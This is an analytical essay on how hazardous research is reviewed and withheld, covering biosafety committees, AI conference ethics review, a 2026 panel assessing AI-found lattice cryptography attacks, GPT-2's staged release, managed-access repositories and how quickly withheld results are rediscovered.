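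*Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) is the best account of what the staff think. It draws on a two-day workshop in Reno, Nevada, in October 2024, where 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers discussed the 2024 policy in two plenary sessions and 16 small groups. Gillum, Knight and Vogel coded more than 200,000 words of transcripts by theme. The organizers invited people through professional networks, so the sample was not random. The policy was due to take effect seven months after the workshop, but the president canceled it first, so the discussions are evidence of what experienced people expected to go wrong rather than of how committees performed.

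Most participants supported the policy's purpose, but many could not tell what it covered. One asked what counted as a "minor modification" and worried that an industrious investigator could imagine how bioterrorists might use basic science. Another pointed out that scientists alter which hosts a microbe infects "all the time" in routine work with *E. coli*, and guessed that the government was really concerned about changes that affect humans. Several feared that two universities would interpret the same sentence in opposite ways. Participants also recognized that a stricter list of agents would bring back the old problem of missing risks that were not on it.

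No one at the workshop gave the same project to several committees to measure inconsistency, but a form that Cornell drafted, which Bohn and colleagues reproduced, suggests how it could arise. Investigators using the form had to refer any project that involved either a listed agent or one of the nine listed outcomes, although Category 1 of the policy required both. This is cautious, but it sends the committee more work than a literal reading of the policy would. Investigators also had to say whether someone could "directly" misapply the results, even though the 2024 policy had dropped the word "directly". A participant in Reno had struggled with its definition four months earlier.

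### What review costs

Sherry Bohn, president of an international association of biosafety professionals, reported that institutions could not estimate the cost of complying because the requirements were too unclear. She expected universities to need more administrative staff, though many public universities were short of money and biosafety committees were already hard to staff. Cornell had brought in people from research administration, safety, computing and the legal office, and had assigned one employee to coordinate the program.

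Review would also burden research. Bohn warned that important topics could become "too hard" to study, and cited an earlier pause in gain-of-function work that had interrupted preparations for the annual flu vaccine at St. Jude, a children's research hospital. At the workshop, one participant wondered whether the university would have to go back through 200 existing projects. Another asked what a risk mitigation plan should contain and who would grade it.

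Participants also asked what this work would achieve. Gillum and colleagues heard the policy compared to airport security theater. One person predicted that investigators would become "wordsmiths" who describe their projects to avoid review, and another said that flagged research was managed no differently except in how people presented the data. A participant who had served on an intelligence panel replied that the danger was real but very hard to explain outside a classified setting. These are opinions, but they came from people whose job is to make review work, and some of them wanted someone to measure whether it reduced risk. The single federal review body that the 2026 policy requires has no record yet, so its founders could still plan for such a test by sending it some disguised proposals twice.

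### Ethics review at AI conferences

Conferences provide the closest thing AI research has to routine outside review. NeurIPS began ethics review in 2020. Technical reviewers can flag a paper for separate ethics reviewers, who include lawyers, philosophers, social scientists and machine learning researchers. In the first year the conference received about 9,500 papers, and only 13 that were strong enough to be accepted went through ethics review. NeurIPS rejected four of them on ethical grounds, accepted two without conditions, and accepted seven on condition that their authors made changes, which included removing problematic datasets and discussing risks more clearly.

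In 2021 technical reviewers flagged about 3% of some 9,000 submissions, and the conference recruited about a hundred ethics reviewers to assess them. At the same rate, the more than 21,000 papers submitted in 2025 would have produced over 600 cases. Under the 2025 rules, ethics reviewers could comment on a paper but not reject it. Authors could respond to the comments, and the technical reviewers took them into account. In extreme cases, the program chairs could reject a paper on ethical grounds, however good the science was. Other conferences, including ICML and those of the Association for Computational Linguistics, have similar procedures.

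Most of the concerns that NeurIPS lists are about people in the data or affected by an application, such as privacy, consent, discrimination and surveillance. The conference also asks about misuse, and it refuses research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. Authors must complete a checklist on harmful effects and on safeguards for releasing risky models or data. But under the instructions, they needn't point out that a general method for optimizing neural networks could help people train deepfake generators faster. The researcher's speed-up is a method of this kind, so she could leave the subject out, and acceleration gets no review.

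A conference does not withhold research by rejecting a paper for ethical reasons. NeurIPS lets authors post their papers online before and during review, and many do. Rejection denies a paper the prestige of publication and perhaps some readers. Review of the bird flu papers also came late, but the journals had the only complete versions meant for the public.

Conference reviewers also disagree a lot. In 2021 NeurIPS gave about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees, which reached different decisions on 23% of them. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The experiment tested judgments of scientific quality, not ethics, but there is little reason to expect more agreement about hazards, where reviewers have less practice. A high overall agreement rate could also hide disagreement about hazards. If two committees each flagged 3% of papers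 and never flagged the same one, they would still agree on 94% of papers, because both would clear the rest.

Stanford University has tried reviewing AI projects before funding them. Researchers who apply for grants from its Institute for Human-Centered AI must describe the risks their work poses to society and how they will reduce them, and they get the money only once a faculty panel is satisfied. The panel considered 41 proposals in its first year and eventually approved them all, some after asking for changes. In a survey afterward, 58% of the researchers who responded thought the process had influenced the design of their project. That is a better measure of the panel's effect than the number of rejections, although researchers who want its approval again have a reason to answer favorably.

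### The lattice papers of November 2026

A new kind of panel appeared in November 2026 to assess an attack that an internal Claude model had found on newer encryption standards. The attack concerns lattice cryptography, the branch of mathematics behind those standards. Anthropic later published the attack in full.

Anthropic had already dealt with a smaller case that summer. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an attack that seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that nobody was using yet. According to qtonicquantum's newsletter, *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS*, Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and agreed with them on the timing of the July announcement. The designers had weeks to check the attack, and they withdrew the scheme 17 hours after the announcement. No separate panel was necessary because HAWK's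 small group of designers could judge the result and act on it.

Nobody owns lattice cryptography in that way, and the standards built on it are already in wide use. A panel that calls itself the Cryptography Incident Review Group assessed the new results. Its 21 members come mostly from universities and serve in a personal capacity. On its page, the group advises on how to disclose a break, communicate with the people affected and prepare for the next one.

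Basis Desk's *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026) summarizes the account of Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation. He says that Giacomo Fenzi and Alessandro Chiesa, researchers at the Swiss university EPFL, started the initiative to coordinate AI companies, academics and the US standards agency, NIST. In his account, about 20 lattice specialists met at MIT, and Anthropic then sent out some 26 results. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic says Claude found a new approach to quantum-resistant cryptography problems* (2026) instead reports that the specialists discussed the results at the meeting. The panel confirms only that several of its members received them on November 16, two weeks before publication.

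The group became public when Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to its website. He later wrote that it was independent and not an Anthropic group. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, noted that the website did not explain how the panel chose cases or whether it had any formal authority. Anthropic had the results, decided whom to show them to and set the publication date. Nothing in the panel's stated role would have let it stop publication, although its members could have embarrassed the company by objecting publicly.

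On November 30 Anthropic released four papers and the panel released its judgment. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), Anthropic had found no better way for ordinary computers to attack mainstream lattice systems. The new quantum attack would need far more than 2^1000 operations against even the weakest versions of the two current standards, making it much less efficient than known attacks. Its importance was theoretical, because it showed that if designers scaled up the standards in a certain way, their resistance to quantum computers would grow much more slowly than experts had believed.

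The panel expected people to improve the attack soon and left open whether that would ever threaten real systems. It recommended continuing the move to the new standards, using their highest practical security levels, and designing systems so that operators can replace a scheme quickly. NIST announced on December 3 that it had also assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

The panel worked quickly and competently. It reached a clear conclusion in two weeks, published that conclusion and its reasoning on the day they were needed, and explained how it had estimated the cost of the attack, partly by using AI models to optimize it. Anthropic had supplied machine-checked proofs, so the panel could concentrate on what the results meant for people who rely on encryption. The case was also easier than bird flu. The panel had to decide how worried people should be, and it concluded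 that they should not be very worried.

### Rumors and leaks

Keeping the results quiet for two weeks was harder than assessing them. Rumors spread that AI had broken RSA, one of the most widely used encryption methods, and Martin reported false claims to that effect on social media. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, described how the panel's website added to the speculation. The site listed eminent cryptographers and promised a forthcoming statement, and people concluded from the existence of an emergency-response group that there was an emergency.

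Drake blamed accidental leaks, saying that too many people had seen the results and had discussed them on Slack rather than on an encrypted messaging service. He also recalled that Anthropic had moved publication from November 25 to November 27 and then to November 30, which left a holiday weekend for the rumors to grow. Knodel praised the panel but wished everyone had waited for the disclosure. It would be more realistic to expect that people won't wait. A permanent panel with a plain website and regularly scheduled statements would attract less attention than one that appears just before a big announcement.

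The leaks also show a conflict between thorough, trusted review and secrecy. Twenty-one experts with different specialties are more likely to catch a mistake than three, and outsiders are more likely to trust them, but each extra person makes a leak more likely. A leak of the lattice results was tolerable because they put nobody in immediate danger.

### The discoveries that stayed secret

The weaknesses that AI companies found in the internet's current cryptography were handled very differently. Anthropic and OpenAI say they consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA) warned of discoveries affecting systems in current use but did not describe them. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's cybersecurity agency, told journalists the next day that these discoveries were "not in the same ballpark" as the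 lattice work. But Martin reported that Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack required a quantum computer.

The secret soon became public. On December 8, *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) relayed a *New York Times* report that the weakness was in elliptic curve cryptography, which protects web browsing, messaging and banking. According to the newspaper's sources, Anthropic had known about it since at least October and OpenAI had replicated it in November, but the companies' statement describes the two discoveries as separate. Neither account explains how the attack works.

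No public body assessed these findings as the panel assessed the lattice results. The companies have not disclosed who in the government advised them, what standard those officials applied, or whether the government could have overruled a decision to publish. They did give some reasons, saying that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act and that they plan to move their own systems to newer cryptography in the first half of 2027, with the most important ones finishing sooner. They have not announced a date for releasing the methods.

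The extra secrecy is understandable, since a panel of 21 people had just failed to keep a harmless secret. But outsiders now have a detailed independent review of the harmless discovery and almost no information about how anyone reviewed the dangerous one. The two companies could narrow this gap without revealing the mathematics by naming the officials or agencies responsible for the decision, setting a date for reconsidering it, and promising that independent cryptographers will eventually see the full record. The panel's request that AI companies share what they tried, which systems held up and how much effort they spent would be a good basis for that record.

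### Comparing the bodies

The bodies differ most in what starts a review and in what reviewers can do afterward. The row on university committees describes the 2024 rules, which are the most detailed but never took effect.

| Body | Trigger | Members | Stage | Power | Appeal | Published reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US biosecurity board, 2011–12 | Government request | Outside experts chosen by the government | Finished papers | Advice only | No formal appeal, but a second review after revision | Yes |
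| University committee (IRE), 2024 rules | Investigator refers her own project | At least five people | Before funding, then at least once a year | Assesses the project and drafts a plan that the funding agency must approve | Yes | Procedures, but not individual cases |
| NeurIPS ethics reviewers | Technical reviewer flags a paper | Volunteers from several fields | Submitted papers | Comments only; program chairs can reject | Authors can respond | Not usually for rejected papers |
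| Cryptography panel, November 2026 | Anthropic shares its results | 21 cryptographers | Finished results, two weeks before release | Advice only | None | Yes |
| US government consultation on unpublished weaknesses | Companies report a discovery | Not public | After discovery | Not public | Not public | No |

The two expert panels with only advisory power published their reasons. The university committees had more control over research but disclosed much less about particular cases, partly because a committee that can hold up a grant doesn't have to persuade people, as an advisory panel does. It would be easy to ask universities to publish a short, anonymous summary of each decision a year later. The summaries would show other universities how the committee had interpreted the rules and help reduce the inconsistency that the staff in Reno feared.

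Nearly every trigger in the table also depends on someone who might prefer to avoid review. Investigators refer themselves, and companies choose what to report. The flag at NeurIPS comes from a reviewer with no stake in the paper, but that reviewer may have no training in recognizing hazards. Internal arrangements at AI companies also rely on people coming forward, since even Conjecture's coordinator could act only on secrets that employees brought to him. The clearest attempt to fix this is the 2026 biology policy's audits of investigators who answered no. A conference could do something similar by sending a small random sample of unflagged papers to its ethics reviewers.

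Drake told his interviewers that the cryptography panel's organizers hope to turn it into an independent nonprofit. They will then have to decide who pays for it, how it chooses cases, and whether a company that asks for its opinion can keep an unwelcome answer private.

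## Whether withholding prevents harm

A review body can judge a result correctly and still prevent no harm by withholding it, because the people it worries about may get the same knowledge another way. Both framings assume that withholding a result changes what others can do. Since 2019, outsiders have copied or rediscovered several things that companies withheld, which provides some evidence of how much withholding changes and for how long.

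### What publication does for attackers and defenders

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe set out the factors that determine whether publishing a result increases or reduces misuse. They left out the other benefits of publication, such as economic growth, so a result could increase misuse and still be worth publishing.

Shevlane and Dafoe first ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway. Attackers might each discover it themselves, or one might tell the rest. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately exclude the possibility that another research group would publish it, because they want each researcher to ask what decision she would like the whole field to make, rather than what difference her own paper makes. That is a sensible way to write a norm, but it doesn't predict what one researcher's silence will achieve if others ignore the norm.

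A paper helps attackers only if they read it and can use it. Some never read research papers or wouldn't understand them. A few papers contain everything an attacker needs, but many are useless without a lot of money and further expertise. Attackers can sometimes use defensive knowledge to attack, for example by studying how a detector works to evade it.

Publication therefore most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to find it on their own. Who these people are depends on what researchers release. A new insight can help very capable groups that narrowly missed it. Code is more useful to weaker groups, since strong ones can rewrite it from the paper, and trained models are most useful to people who can't afford to train their own. For the interpretability researcher's training speed-up, the zone would contain companies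 that run large training jobs but haven't found the trick. An amateur with a laptop would gain little from it, and a company that already uses it would gain nothing.

Defenders may also have the knowledge already. If there is only one obvious way to misuse a technology, they probably know about it, and a warning adds nothing. If a system has many hidden weaknesses, learning about one is worth much more. The benefit then depends on how many more people will look for a fix after publication and on whether a fix exists, since a superficial change may be enough or the weakness may be built into the system. Any fix also has to reach the people who need it, which is easy if one company can change its website and hard if millions of people must change their locks or habits.

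### Why software security is a poor guide

Much of the early argument about publishing AI research came from computer security. OpenAI called its handling of GPT-2 an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from that field. Its critics used ideas from the same field, arguing that attackers would build their own models anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat. Shevlane and Dafoe compare software with other cases and think these arguments often hold for software, but only because it is unusually easy to repair.

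| Published knowledge | Is there a fix? | How easily does it spread? |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a program | Usually, within weeks | Easily, often through automatic updates |
| How to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key | Only giving up master keys | Slowly, because somebody has to change the locks in each building |
| How to enrich uranium | No adequate defense against a nuclear bomb | Not applicable |
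| How to imitate a person's voice | Detectors, in theory | Poorly, because somebody would have to monitor calls |

They argue that AI misuse tends to resemble the last row, because AI can stand in for a person. Criminals who faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone exploited the habit of recognizing people by voice, which is useful and can't be replaced with an update. Detectors offer limited help, since attackers can train their systems to evade them. Researchers built a model called Grover to write fake news so that it could be studied. When they filtered out the articles that their detector caught, they found that the remaining ones were harder to detect.

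Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in "a significant fraction of cases". They had no data on how often this happens, so their argument is best read as a warning against assuming that openness favors defenders.

The paper is about misuse and mentions careless use only in an appendix. If we extend its factors to the acceleration of AI progress, they weigh against publishing the speed-up, because the only fix for dangerously capable AI is successful safety research, and nobody knows how long that will take. However, the researcher's explanation of the network might help with that research.

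### Thirty people and one secret

Withholding also fails if somebody leaks the secret. Conjecture used arithmetic to explain why its policy limits each secret to a short list of people. If 30 people know a secret and each keeps it with probability *p*, the chance that all of them keep it is *p*³⁰. That is 74% if *p* is 99%, 21% if it is 95%, and 4% if it is 90%. If five people know the secret and *p* is 95%, the chance is 77%.

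The calculation assumes that each person's discretion is independent of everyone else's. But colleagues share training, habits and loyalties, so they may well be similarly careful. In the extreme case, where either everybody leaks or nobody does, the chance that nobody leaks rises from 21% to 95%. On the other hand, one break-in to a shared server can expose a secret that all 30 people kept.

The figures also leave out time, although Conjecture observes that a secret is easier to keep for a month than for ten years. Suppose that each person has a 95% chance of keeping the secret for ten years, and that the risk is constant over that period. The chance that all 30 keep it is 21% for ten years, 86% for one year and about 99% for one month. A company could therefore rely on a short delay even if permanent secrecy were unrealistic.

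These numbers cover people who say too much, not espionage. Conjecture said its policy was not meant to be "spy-resistant" and left that problem for later. One objection to such policies is that a determined government could probably get the information anyway, in which case secrecy would keep it from everyone except some of the most capable and dangerous organizations in the world.

How much it matters if governments obtain withheld research depends on the harm. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable attackers, since there are many weaker ones. Keeping a recipe for poison away from amateurs is worthwhile even if several governments have read it. Government access is a more serious problem when the harm is faster AI development, because government AI programs are among the few groups that could use a training speed-up at scale.

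### What happened with GPT-2

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published a research paper and the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). According to Packt Hub, it held back the full model, the training data and the training code. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to mass-produce misleading news, spam and phishing messages.

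OpenAI then released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages: 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explains that the gaps between releases gave the company time to analyze risks and benefits as the models grew.

Others copied the full model well before November. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich described copying it with computing time from a Google program, and planned to release the copy on July 1 unless somebody gave a convincing reason not to. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, from August 20, mentions conversations with more than five groups that had replicated the model. It says that none had yet publicly released a full-size version, and that two other language model developers had also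 adopted staged release.

That restraint ended soon afterward, when Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues released a full-size copy of OpenAI's GPT-2, described in *OpenGPT-2*. Two master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models before made the copy by adapting the code from Grover. They estimated the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. Their model performed about as well as OpenAI's on most tests of prediction. Gokaslan and colleagues argued that so many people could do the same that withholding the model gave little protection, and that defenders needed such models to detect machine-written text.

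The staged release therefore delayed public access to a full-size model by a little over six months. But OpenAI had published the method and withheld mainly the files, and the students also relied on another group's open code. The GPT-2 case is good evidence about withholding a trained model after publishing how it works, but much weaker evidence about withholding a result that nobody else knows.

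### Whether the delay did any good

OpenAI's November announcement, *GPT-2 1.5B release*, reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. But people rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than that of the version already public (6.91 out of 10, against 6.72). OpenAI also acknowledged that it couldn't see every threat and that motivated groups could build such models themselves.

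Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, had another reason for the experiment. He told MIT Technology Review that AI researchers would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and that somebody had to create them. By that standard the experiment partly succeeded, since other groups copied the approach.

Clark was later less positive about the staged release. In *Import AI 375*, a 2024 issue of his newsletter, he concluded that the misuses OpenAI had predicted did happen, but mostly with much better systems that came out years later, and that they had so far mattered less than he expected. OpenAI had imagined attackers as skilled as itself, but misuse became common only once the tools were very easy to use. Clark also suspected that the staged release had provoked some of the replications, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong.

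Clark's strongest reason for doubting that anyone could control the technology was how quickly it was getting cheaper. He estimated that the cost of training a model like GPT-2 had fallen from about $50,000 to about $250 in five years. Willison (2026) quotes a calculation that someone can now match GPT-2 in about three hours for $73. Falling costs make long-term control very difficult, but they are a weaker objection to a six-month delay.

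OpenAI's view of the episode also changed. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) describes a company post that presented the caution over GPT-2 as out of proportion to the model's power. Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the release, replied that OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared what it learned, and that many security experts had thanked it. He worried that the company was setting up a burden of proof under which only overwhelming evidence of imminent danger would stop it from releasing models.

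Brundage could be right about the decision even if the delay prevented very little harm. The full model has been freely available since November 2019, and by Clark's account the serious misuse came from its successors. OpenAI couldn't have known that in February 2019, and nine months was a short time to wait to find out.

### Managed access

Managed access is a compromise between publishing everything and publishing nothing. In the H5N1 case, the government had no such system ready when it needed one. When *Science* published a 2025 paper by Wittmann and co-authors on screening orders for synthetic DNA, a managed-access system was already in place. *When AI Meets Biology*, by Microsoft's chief scientific officer, describes how that system works.

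A nonprofit called the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) stores and distributes the sensitive data and code. Researchers apply to IBBIS, stating who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether each applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research. The material is in several tiers, from low-risk summaries to critical software. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to pass the material on.

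Microsoft funded the system with an endowment meant to support it permanently. The material can be released if the danger passes, and another trusted organization can take over if IBBIS can no longer run the system. The editors of *Science* accepted these terms. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard.

This solves several problems that made earlier attempts fail. Other scientists can check the work, a body outside the company handles the requests, and there is a plan for ending secrecy when it is no longer necessary. But few university laboratories could afford to endow such a program for each sensitive paper. A shared repository, paid for by funding agencies or journals, would be more realistic. Every approved reader is also one more person who must keep the secret, which by Conjecture's arithmetic makes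 a leak more likely.

Biosecurity specialists want to extend the approach from papers to software. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter proposes a system for managing access to tools that people could misuse to engineer pathogens. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) explains that Carter's system would base access on how risky each tool is.

Managed access would do much less to prevent acceleration. A committee can turn away someone who has no good reason to study a toxin. But if the interpretability researcher put her speed-up in such a repository, the applicants would include engineers at AI companies who are truthful about their identity, their employer and their wish to train models faster, which is what she was trying to prevent. The committee could admit only safety researchers, but many of them work for the same companies.

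### When others find the same thing

No access system can stop people from making a discovery on their own. Beren, who had often found supposedly secret ideas in the published literature, compares capabilities research to an efficient market. So many well-funded people are looking for improvements, and sharing what they find, that an outsider's idea has probably been tried already. If so, keeping it quiet prevents no harm. This is a good argument about untested ideas, but it applies less well to the interpretability researcher, who has measured her speed-up.

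People who favor secrecy can reply that a delay of months is still worth having, especially if advanced AI is as close as Conjecture believed. But withholding one result for six months delays advanced AI by less than that. If the result lets a company train models a third faster, the company can do in six months what would otherwise have taken eight, so withholding it for six months delays the company by at most about two months. The true figure is probably lower, because training speed is only one of the limits on progress.

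A recent case from cryptography shows how short the delay can be. In March 2026, Google published an estimate of what a quantum computer would need to break elliptic curve cryptography, but withheld its circuits, the detailed designs for the calculation. Instead, it published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify that a circuit exists without seeing it. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that Google wanted to support its figures because unsubstantiated estimates could themselves damage confidence in cryptocurrencies.

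PostQuantum's *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) reported on June 2 that the circuits had stayed secret for about two months. *The Countdown Clock Shrinks*, by akmaier, identifies the person who rediscovered them as André Schrottenloher, a researcher in Rennes, France. His designs were about as efficient as Google's and slightly better by some measures.

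Gidney, who worked on the paper, wrote that Google's team had not expected secrecy to last: "we didn't expect the proofs to survive the year". He explained that keeping one secret requires keeping others. Circuits for attacking elliptic curves use the same adders and multipliers as many other quantum circuits, so anyone who publishes a better multiplier reveals part of the attack. The researcher with the speed-up would have the same problem, because she could hardly explain in full how the network stores information without revealing that one component does very little.

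The proof may also have helped Google's rivals by showing them how good a circuit could be. Bostrom had warned that a demonstration alone can be enough to keep a competitor trying. Eigen Labs turned Google's paper into a public benchmark, where anyone could try to do better. Quantum Zeitgeist's *WarpSpeed says its AI cuts quantum* describes an AI-produced circuit that needs 993,181 of the most resource-intensive operations. PostQuantum gives about 2.6 million for Google's circuit, which used 30 fewer quantum bits.

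### AI and the length of the delay

AI systems can shorten the delay by letting many people search for the same thing at once. The clearest evidence is from software security. The Linux kernel's *Security bugs*, the project's instructions for reporting flaws, now tells people to treat any bug they found with AI as public, because the security team had learned that several researchers often find the same such bug on the same day. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports* quotes Torvalds, who created Linux, as calling bugs found with AI "pretty much by definition not secret".

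Other maintainers have reached similar conclusions. In May, Coopersmith (2026), an engineer at Oracle, circulated a proposal to stop embargoing easily discovered flaws, which means no longer keeping them secret until a fix comes out. He listed the developers of Linux and of several widely used internet address servers as apparently agreeing. This is a significant change because Shevlane and Dafoe had treated software as the field where brief secrecy works best.

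Under Linux's rules, reporters still must not publish a reproducer, the code that triggers the bug, although they may say they have one. An expert can probably write that code from a description, but many less skilled attackers can't. Withholding it therefore protects against people in the Goldilocks zone as long as they lack an AI system that can write it for them.

The same thing could happen with AI research results, though this is an inference from neighboring fields. Suppose five other laboratories could each find the speed-up independently, at a constant rate of once every five years on average. The first would find it after one year on average. If AI makes all five work four times as fast, the average time to the first rediscovery falls to three months. Rediscovery might be slower than for bugs, because testing a training method at scale takes expensive computing power, but a speed-up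 is easy to measure once somebody has tried it.

The value of a delay depends on what people can do in the meantime, so a shorter delay isn't necessarily worth less. If AI speeds up safety research as much as it speeds up rediscovery, three months might allow as much useful work as a year did before. But replacing the encryption in banks and government offices will not speed up nearly as much, because people have to install and test the new systems. In the expected-harm formula, likely rediscovery reduces *c*, the share of the harm that publication adds. Because rediscovery is likely, anyone who withholds a dangerous result should also immediately start warning the people who can fix the problem, rather than waiting until the secret is about to come out.
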